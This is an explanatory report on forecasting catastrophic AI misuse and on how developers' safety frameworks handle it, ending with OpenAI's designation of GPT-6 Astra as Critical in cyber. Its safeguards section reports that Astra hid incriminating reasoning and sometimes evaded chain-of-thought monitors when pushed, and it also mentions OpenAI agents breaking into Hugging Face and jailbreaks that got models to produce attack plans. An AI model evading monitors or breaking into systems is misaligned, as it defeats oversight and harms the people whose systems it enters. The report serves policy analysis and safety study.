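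There are many more attempts at cybercrime, so the lack of a catastrophe is stronger evidence. None of Anthropic's 832 banned accounts is known to have caused a billion-dollar loss. If every account had the same independent chance of causing one, this record would rule out a chance above roughly one in 280, by the 5% standard applied earlier to terrorist attacks. But even at one in 1,000, the same number of accounts each year would cause such a loss about every 14 months on average, with a better than 40% chance of none in the first year. The calculation also leaves out the accounts Anthropic never found and everyone who used another company's model.

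## Expert forecasts and risk estimates

No catastrophe has yet been traced to an AI model, so researchers can't calculate the chance of catastrophic misuse from past cases. Instead, they ask experts for a probability, or they break an attack into steps, estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Surveys are quick, but readers can't see how the experts reached their answers. Estimating each step lets readers follow the reasoning, though every uncertain step makes the final number less certain.

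### The 2025 survey on biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. FRI calls it the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if models reached certain abilities.

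The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the test of practical laboratory knowledge described earlier. Over ten years, these yearly risks compound to about 3% and 14%.

These figures cover more than misuse. A "human-caused" epidemic could also start with a laboratory accident or a state weapons programme, so terrorists account for only part of the 0.3%. The death threshold is also much higher than in most definitions, at 2,000 times the 50 deaths in the American state laws. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be a catastrophe under every definition that gives a figure, but it would fall below the threshold used here.

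AI also does not account for all of the rise to 1.5%. A forecaster who imagines a 2028 in which models match top virologists may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and better biological design software, and raise the estimate for those reasons.

FRI also asked experts how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert's estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, close to its original level, with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, including keeping them proprietary and making them harder to jailbreak. This reduction of nearly three-quarters is encouraging, but the model safeguards depend on developers keeping the relevant abilities out of open-weight models, which trail the best proprietary models by only months.

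### What has happened since

Most of the forecasters did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. The forecasters were wrong by roughly five years on a question about the near future of AI, the easiest part of the survey to check.

The current risk may be lower than 1.5%. The experts had treated a high score on a written test as a sign of much greater danger, but a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the sign is weaker than they thought. Beginners in the trial who used AI models, including o3, were no more likely than the control group to complete the core tasks. However, the trial was too small to be conclusive.

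The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second round of forecasts on that trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on many earlier questions, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts moved much closer together once they had seen each other's answers. Some of that agreement probably reflects the new evidence, but people also tend to move towards the group, so participants may know less than the narrower range suggests.

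The participants predicted that if a future trial of the same design found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would double. This is hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which a fivefold rise in risk was associated with a set of abilities that included a high score on a written test. A fivefold uplift in laboratory work ought to be more alarming than a test score. The second group may have included some of AI's effect in its starting estimate, or may have thought that beginners are a small part of the danger. Even so, the contrast suggests that the size of the forecast rise depends heavily on how the question is asked.

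### A model of cyber misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the expected yearly harm from a set of representative attack scenarios. For each scenario, it multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the harm a successful attack does.

They first estimated these quantities for attackers using little or no AI, drawing on threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review. Next they chose measurable indicators of AI ability and estimated how the four quantities would change as the indicators rose. Some of these estimates came from AI models and others from nine security experts in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Finally, a computer drew a value for each quantity at random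 from its plausible range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. This procedure, called a Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The main weakness is that only one specialist reviewed each baseline and only one person checked all the estimates from AI models for implausible values. Using AI models to estimate how much AI helps attackers is cheap, and it lets researchers update many scenarios whenever a new model comes out. But the models were trained on much of the same published material that the experts read, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the estimates are correct.

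An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), divides a cyberattack into six components: the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of getting through each of three successive stages, and the economic damage. The researchers asked experts to translate AI test results into a probability for only one of the three stages.

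They also pointed out that one stage can be split into the chance that an attacker has access to the necessary capability and the chance of success given that access. This helps compare proprietary and open-weight models. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model gives anyone who can use it freely a 20% chance of completing a stage, and that nobody can complete it otherwise. The average chance is 2% if the model is proprietary and its safeguards keep out nine in ten attackers, and 20% if its weights are public, although a test of the model's ability would give the same result in both cases.

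### How the uncertainty multiplies

The next table shows a short chain of estimates for a destructive terrorist attack. All the numbers are invented. For each quantity, the analyst is 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and high figures, which differ by a factor of ten.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to attack | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
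| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $3 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $0.8 million | $100 million | $8.1 billion |

The highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. This range overstates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because the analyst is unlikely to be far too low on all four quantities at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this and, with ranges of this shape, would put the expected loss between about $8 million and $800 million with 90% confidence, a factor of 100.

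However, the errors may not be independent. An analyst who overrates terrorists will probably overestimate how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is again a factor of 10,000. A simulation that treats the steps as unrelated therefore produces too narrow a range.

Most of the simulated results are small, but a few very large ones raise the average to about $215 million, more than twice the central estimate. The average is the figure to compare with the cost of safeguards.

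Comparisons are more reliable than totals. If a new model triples the chance that an attempt succeeds and changes nothing else, the expected loss triples, whether it started at $1 million or $1 billion. People can therefore use a chain of estimates to judge which of two models is more dangerous, or which stage a safeguard should target, even when the total is almost useless.

Chained probability estimates can also be wrong in ways that an uncertainty range doesn't capture. A chain with many steps will underestimate the risk if it assumes a single route and a single try, because a real attacker can start again after a mistake or choose an easier route.

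### Estimates for terrorism

Models of bioterrorism have the same structure as the cyber models but far fewer past attacks to draw on.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, aims to turn the results of biological ability tests into estimates of risk. Its inputs include a forecasting survey run with FRI's help, which plays the role that threat intelligence plays in the cyber model. The risk estimates are therefore not fully independent of expert forecasts. If forecasters misjudge how much a test score matters, a model built on their answers will contain the same mistake.

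*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives its estimates in words rather than numbers to avoid false precision. It considers whether more wars outside the great powers would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism through the spread of AI capabilities, AI-assisted planning and AI-enabled coordination between groups. It rates an overall increase in expected harm as "likely or probable". For coordination, it rates an increase in each of attempts, success rate and severity as only a "realistic possibility", with low confidence.

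British intelligence analysts use "likely or probable" for chances of roughly 55% to 75% and "realistic possibility" for roughly 40% to 50%. These ratings describe how likely a rise is, not how large it would be, so "likely or probable" could describe a 10% rise or a tenfold one. The paper adds that the true effect could be lower than its assessment or significantly higher, particularly for biological terrorism. The evidence probably doesn't support a more precise estimate, but this leaves governments without a number to compare with the cost of safeguards.

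### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem, published on October 15, 2026, assumes that the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It presents two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

Stephen Casper, one of the four authors, explained their thinking in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. They define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and took these figures from laws on frontier AI. The definition is narrower than the laws because it requires the attacker to be a terrorist. A cyberattack by a state's military intelligence service, like NotPetya, might not qualify however much damage it caused.

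Casper expects the attack to come from an open-weight model or from a proprietary model with poor safeguards. He thinks the full set of available safeguards, from refusal training to monitoring of users, makes a proprietary model very secure, though not perfectly. According to Casper, removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and about 15,000 models with their refusals removed are already available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Many of those are probably too weak to help with a serious attack, so the number is better evidence that people want such models than that the models are dangerous.

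Casper's expectations differ a good deal in how easily events could prove them wrong:

| Casper's expectation | What would count against it | Difficulty in judging it |
|---|---|---|
| The source will be an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded proprietary one | An attack through a proprietary model with the full set of safeguards | People may call any safeguards that failed "poor" |
| The main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber attacks | A first major attack with guns or ordinary explosives | How much AI must contribute is unclear |
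| An open-weight model may match the cyber ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026 | No such model by then | Tests may disagree about what counts as a match |
| There are credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not already | Nothing specific | A risk can be credible without an attack |
| Something will eventually happen | Nothing specific | There is no deadline |

For proprietary models, the most important prediction is that an attacker would use a poorly safeguarded model. Testing it requires listing now which models count as well safeguarded. Otherwise, if an attacker used a leading company's model, critics would look for a safeguard that failed and would surely find one. The model could then be counted as poorly safeguarded, and the prediction could never be wrong.

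*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), republished by Homeland Security News Wire, describes a November report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. When the office's investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. The more likely explanation seems to be that these proprietary models have much stronger safeguards for biological weapons than for bombs, since developers have concentrated on CBRN weapons, but their safeguards could also be poor overall. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which is also a reason to doubt that the full set of safeguards is as secure as Casper thinks, although he allows for some failures.

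The expectation about the type of attack can be challenged in a similar way. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as CBRN weapons. Former Boko Haram members said AI had helped them learn to turn drones into weapons, but Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, writes that the group's use of AI has not reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks. However, if advice from AI about tactics or explosives were enough to make an attack "AI-enabled", the first major event could go unrecognised.

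The open-weight forecast is the only one in the table with a date close enough to be useful soon. It rests on Casper's estimate that open-weight models stay about six months behind, which is within the range AISI measured for cyber ability. A correct forecast would support his view of how capabilities spread but would be weak evidence that anyone will use them for terrorism.

### How far to trust the numbers

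Good forecasters learn from frequent feedback, but they get almost none on catastrophic risks. By the 5% standard used earlier, ruling out a 1.5% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people would take about 200 years without one. The nine Belfer predictions would also provide little feedback, because they all concern the same first attack. Several could be wrong together if that attack is a surprise, or right together because of one lucky guess about its general character.

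The resolved questions concern AI rather than attackers, and the errors went in opposite directions. Forecasters expected a model to pass the virology test later than one did, while the researchers who planned the laboratory trial expected far more beginners to succeed, with or without AI, than actually did. No simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have fixed both errors.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can give probabilities only to the catastrophes they have thought of, and that they tend to infer future risks from past experience. The paper calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool takes the largest river he has seen to be the largest there is. For example, a cyber model whose damage estimates come from historical cases will have trouble estimating the damage from an attack ten times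 as costly as NotPetya. The paper proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios, then estimate their likelihood and cost. This should catch some omissions, but it can also inflate the total risk estimate, because a vivid scenario tends to seem more likely than it is.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical of catastrophe estimates in general. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment. They accept that criminals and other non-state actors could use AI to do terrible damage, but want people to examine the routes to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. This criticism applies more strongly to a survey, which may give only a probability, than to a chain, whose assumptions are visible. It is also a good reason to publish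 the low and high estimates alongside the central one.

The choice of experts can change a risk estimate. People who specialise in biosecurity probably chose the field partly because they consider the threat serious. They also know more about viruses than about terrorists, so they can better judge whether an attempt would work than how many people will make one. The terrorism scholars at CSIS have the opposite expertise, and they expect most groups to prefer simple, proven weapons. Forecasters who break the risk into a chain of steps can use both kinds of knowledge, by asking the terrorism scholars about attempts and the biosecurity specialists about success, but they can't separate the two if they ask everyone for one overall probability.

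The field is also small. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks Roger Brent, who has argued that current models already increase the risk of biological weapons, as well as Ella Guest, an author of the RAND planning trial, and Alex Kleinman, an author of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Consulting them was sensible, and they don't all agree. But when the same few dozen people run the experiments, advise the modellers and answer the surveys, several similar estimates may provide little more evidence than one.

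## How developers' safety frameworks treat catastrophic misuse

Developers have to decide whether to release each new model, however uncertain the forecasts are. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for making that decision. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires if a model has them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates the first such policy to September of that year and counts twelve in total.

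The frameworks share a basic method, in which the developer uses a threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The goal is to prevent harm, but developers measure ability because they can test it before any harm occurs.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI's stated goal is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

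- **Plausible:** the company can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the ability that matters.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's severity threshold.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm on that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

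Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The first two are mainly about misuse.

Requiring risks to be measurable is practical, but it leaves the risks that are hardest to test with the least formal protection. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research category", partly because OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about them. Political persuasion is not in the framework, and OpenAI deals with it through its usage rules.

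OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
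| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

A "novice" here is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. Neither biological threshold therefore covers an expert who wants to make a known weapon. A model that saved that expert months of work but was little use to novices would stay below High. This gap could matter in practice, since the scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases were all trained.

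OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemistry, because biological weapons could kill more people. But if chemistry depends less on tacit knowledge, as Aum Shinrikyo's record suggests, a model might be useful for a chemical attack before it could pass the tests for a biological one.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results, considers how reliable they are and can order deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can reject it. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

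If a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because an employee, an intruder or the model itself could cause harm before release. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards in April 2025, so its framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

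### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, expecting to define them once it knew more.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections against misuse mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with relatively modest resources and expertise. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026).

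Version 3.0, from February 2026, largely replaced this scheme. Anthropic (2026) explained in the announcement that its capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

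Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do separately from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. The report includes any gap between Anthropic's own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

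In the rewrite, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it didn't mention the change in its announcement. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. This isn't much of a commitment, since every company has that freedom.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that has promised something impossible will be tempted to reinterpret the promise when it has to act on it. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. But the change also means that outsiders can no longer point to a level of danger at which Anthropic has said it will stop.

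The policy now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). In May 2026, version 3.3 reworded the CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from the log whether the new wording makes the threshold easier or harder to reach, so they have to compare the two texts.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's log concerns cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta treat cyber risk as a formal category. Anthropic has still acted on the danger by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and it bans accounts that use Claude for hacking. But without a threshold, the policy doesn't commit the company to similar precautions for the next model.

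### Google and Meta

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" for three kinds of misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. The April 2026 update added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

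Google's CBRN levels concern actors with low to medium resources. Like OpenAI, Google measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI. Its framework has only one critical level for each kind of misuse, and none specifically for experts who want to invent a new weapon.

Because a model can improve between full assessments, Google sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response, which may include stronger safeguards. If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google may instead raise the alert threshold.

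A model at a critical level also needs a safety case before public release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. The developer therefore has to show why the model is safe enough, and a lack of evidence counts against release. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

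Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for the weights of all models at its critical misuse levels. For CBRN, it reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. That is probably true, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them. For cyber misuse, Google accepts that states might want the weights, but thinks automated defences could limit the damage and that tighter security would slow innovation too much.

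Meta's framework, described earlier, covers the widest range of actors of the four and is the only one to include long-running fraud.

| Developer | Misuse with a formal threshold | Main actors | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical, cyber | Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | People with modest resources, and more capable weapons developers | Safeguards the company has chosen for itself, and public risk reports |
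| Google | CBRN, cyber, manipulation | Actors with low to medium resources (CBRN) | Risk assessment and safety case before public release, protection of weights |
| Meta | Chemical, biological, cyber, including fraud | Unskilled small groups to well-resourced experts | High-risk cyber abilities for trusted customers |

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, while a risk threshold is a limit on the chance or amount of harm. A model can cross one without crossing the other.

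The same model can be above or below a risk limit depending on its safeguards and who can use it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government accepts at most a 0.01% chance per year that a given model will lead to a catastrophe. A developer's model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, so it has crossed the capability threshold. If anyone could use it without safeguards, the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 0.2%. Safeguards that stop nine in ten attackers would reduce that to 0.02%, still twice the limit. Also restricting the model to vetted laboratories might reduce it to 0.002%, well within the limit.

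Developers mostly use capability thresholds because a total risk estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, as the earlier chain of estimates showed. But they still have to judge risk. OpenAI has to decide when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger, and Google has to decide when the remaining risk is "acceptable". Neither company gives a number, so the frameworks provide no way to settle a disagreement between two reviewers who agree about what a model can do but not about whether to release it.

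A model reaches Google's critical level for CBRN if its help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". This criterion is closer to what people care about than one based on capability alone, but it is harder to apply. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which no test of the model can measure.

### The first precautionary determinations

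Developers have usually treated a model as having crossed a threshold when they decided they could no longer be sure it lacked a dangerous ability, even though in theory a model either has the ability or doesn't.

Anthropic did this first, in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but the results weren't a strong argument that the risks were high either. Anthropic supported the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues to get better evidence, but the trial did not settle the question.

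The main change for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened the security of the model's weights. In the same month, however, it amended the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The revision may have reflected what the company's security could realistically achieve, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it was coming into use.

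In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its High capability level in biology and that it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and consulting outside experts. In July, it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but did not claim to have shown that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI took a little longer to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. In December 2025, a Bloomberg brief reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level, training models to respond safely to harmful requests, and setting up an advisory council of experienced cyber defenders (Coulton, 2025). The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026.

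These decisions follow from the general argument for acting before there is proof. They also show that doing so can be practical, since Anthropic considered the burden of ASL-3 on its operations reasonable. But Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we aren't sure" proved a weak argument for that.

Precautions also tend to stay in place once adopted, because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability in one model will rarely be able to rule it out in a better one. The developer must then judge whether its models have reached the next threshold, where safeguards cost more and the company has more to lose by being cautious.

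### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote that early test results for its unreleased model Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The company had reached this conclusion the night before.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

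The episode came a few weeks after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company responded to both events together. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28.

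On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it did so because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the company described success against only a few. It may have had other evidence, or it may have generalised from those results. Generalising would be sensible, because a developer shouldn't have to wait for a model to compromise critical infrastructure before applying the strictest safeguards.

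Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend these to more defenders later.

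This sequence is hard to reconcile with the framework's instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused a lot of work in August, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. By the time the company formally designated the model Critical, it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so the instruction to halt never fully took effect. OpenAI arguably acted early, as the framework intended, by imposing controls before it was certain. But one could also object that a developer that chooses the date of the designation can always make sure the safeguards are ready first.

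OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before reaching Critical, but it released Astra without doing so. On August 18, it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage from research to release in November, but no revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by December 1. The standard for the most dangerous class of model is therefore spread across several blog posts, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company follows it.

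| Date | Developer and model | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 as a precaution | Filters for dangerous biology and chemistry, tighter security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Stronger misuse safeguards and security |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cyber | Cyber safeguards, strengthened with each later release |
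| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cyber | Some work paused, isolation, universal monitoring |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Designated Critical in cyber | More refusals, advanced cyber work for selected testers |

### Layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards against catastrophic misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan with four layers. The company would check who gets access to a less restricted model, filter requests and answers in real time, examine suspicious exchanges more closely afterwards, and look for new jailbreaks so it could quickly fix the weaknesses. OpenAI similarly trains its model to refuse, adds classifiers around it, and has investigators who identify and ban malicious users.

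A real-time filter can stop a dangerous answer halfway through, but it has to be fast and use little compute. Slower checks can consider more context, but they finish after the user already has the answer. They are still useful against an attacker who needs help for weeks, but less so against one who needs a single piece of information.

Slower checks also help with false alarms. If one request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches it but also flags one harmless request in 1,000, the filter raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. If a more capable model then reviews the flagged requests and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about ten false alarms remain, which people can examine. In Anthropic's plan, a small model scanned everything and a more capable one reviewed whatever looked suspicious.

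The best published numbers for Astra are its refusal rates. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

An 8.5% success rate for attackers is still far too high for refusals to work alone. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a working method can reuse it. Account monitoring helps partly by limiting how often someone can try. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem high-risk.

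The refusal figures come from OpenAI's own tests, which used a set of difficult jailbreaks that doesn't represent ordinary attackers. The figures also measure only one layer of safeguards, so they understate the protection of the whole system. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The evidence that safeguards are improving is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about how many determined attackers they stop.

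Some safeguards may also become weaker as models improve. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra controlled this text better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This matters most for misalignment, but a monitor that misses what a model is doing could also miss a criminal's instructions.

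Safeguards use computing power and can block legitimate work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its research systems used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also expected Astra's protections to interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from using the model to fix their own security weaknesses. Each month that defenders can't use the best model also shortens their head start over attackers with open-weight models.

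### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI and Google can both loosen their own requirements if another company has already released an equally dangerous model. The reasoning, as with a moving baseline, is that attackers could get similar help elsewhere.

OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to another developer's model only if it rigorously confirms that the model exists, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. If every company followed this last rule, a single careless developer could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level, but not below it.

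In deciding whether a risk is acceptable, Google considers, among other factors, whether similar models are available with few safeguards. If they are, it may conclude that a release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's does not require the company to announce adjustments made for this reason. Google also points out that some protections are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them.

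These clauses matter because once an open-weight model reaches the same level of ability, usually within months, a proprietary developer could argue that its own safeguards no longer serve much purpose. Those safeguards would still hinder some attackers, because proprietary services are easier to use and not every attacker will take the trouble to run a model themselves. Former Boko Haram members, for instance, mostly named commercial chatbots. Removing the safeguards would make things easier for people like them, even if a more technically skilled group could switch to an open-weight model and lose nothing.

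### Who judges the developers

The most basic criticism of the frameworks is that each company writes its own limits, decides whether its models have reached them, and can change them later. OpenAI, for example, defines the "Critical" level on its scale and decides when its models reach it. Companies' definitions and tests also differ, so nobody can say with much confidence whether an OpenAI model rated High is more or less dangerous than a Google model that has reached a critical capability level.

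Developers have a mixed record of following their safety frameworks. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied it, and later gave up its pledge to pause. OpenAI's promised revision is late. But OpenAI also delayed a valuable model and publicly announced that it might have reached the highest danger level, which a company that cared only about sales might have avoided. Anthropic admits in its log that in the policy's first year, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round of testing was three days late. Such small admissions do the company little harm, but they at least suggest that someone was checking.

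Companies have added some outside scrutiny. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI may ask outside specialists to test its models or safeguards, and it promised to work with government agencies on Astra. In most of these cases, the company still decides whether a review happens or what to do about the findings.

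Anthropic defends voluntary frameworks by pointing to their spread. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, and the same ideas later influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. On this view, the frameworks let companies learn which rules were workable before legislators imposed them.

### What the law adds

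Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's law and the EU Code also call for such frameworks. A company that ignores its own published policy may therefore be breaking the law. The rules on false statements and Illinois's yearly audits, described earlier, make it harder for a company to break its policy secretly.

But the laws largely let developers choose their own capability thresholds. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and applied the right safeguards, but will find it much harder to argue that the threshold was too high. Legally requiring companies to follow their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less.

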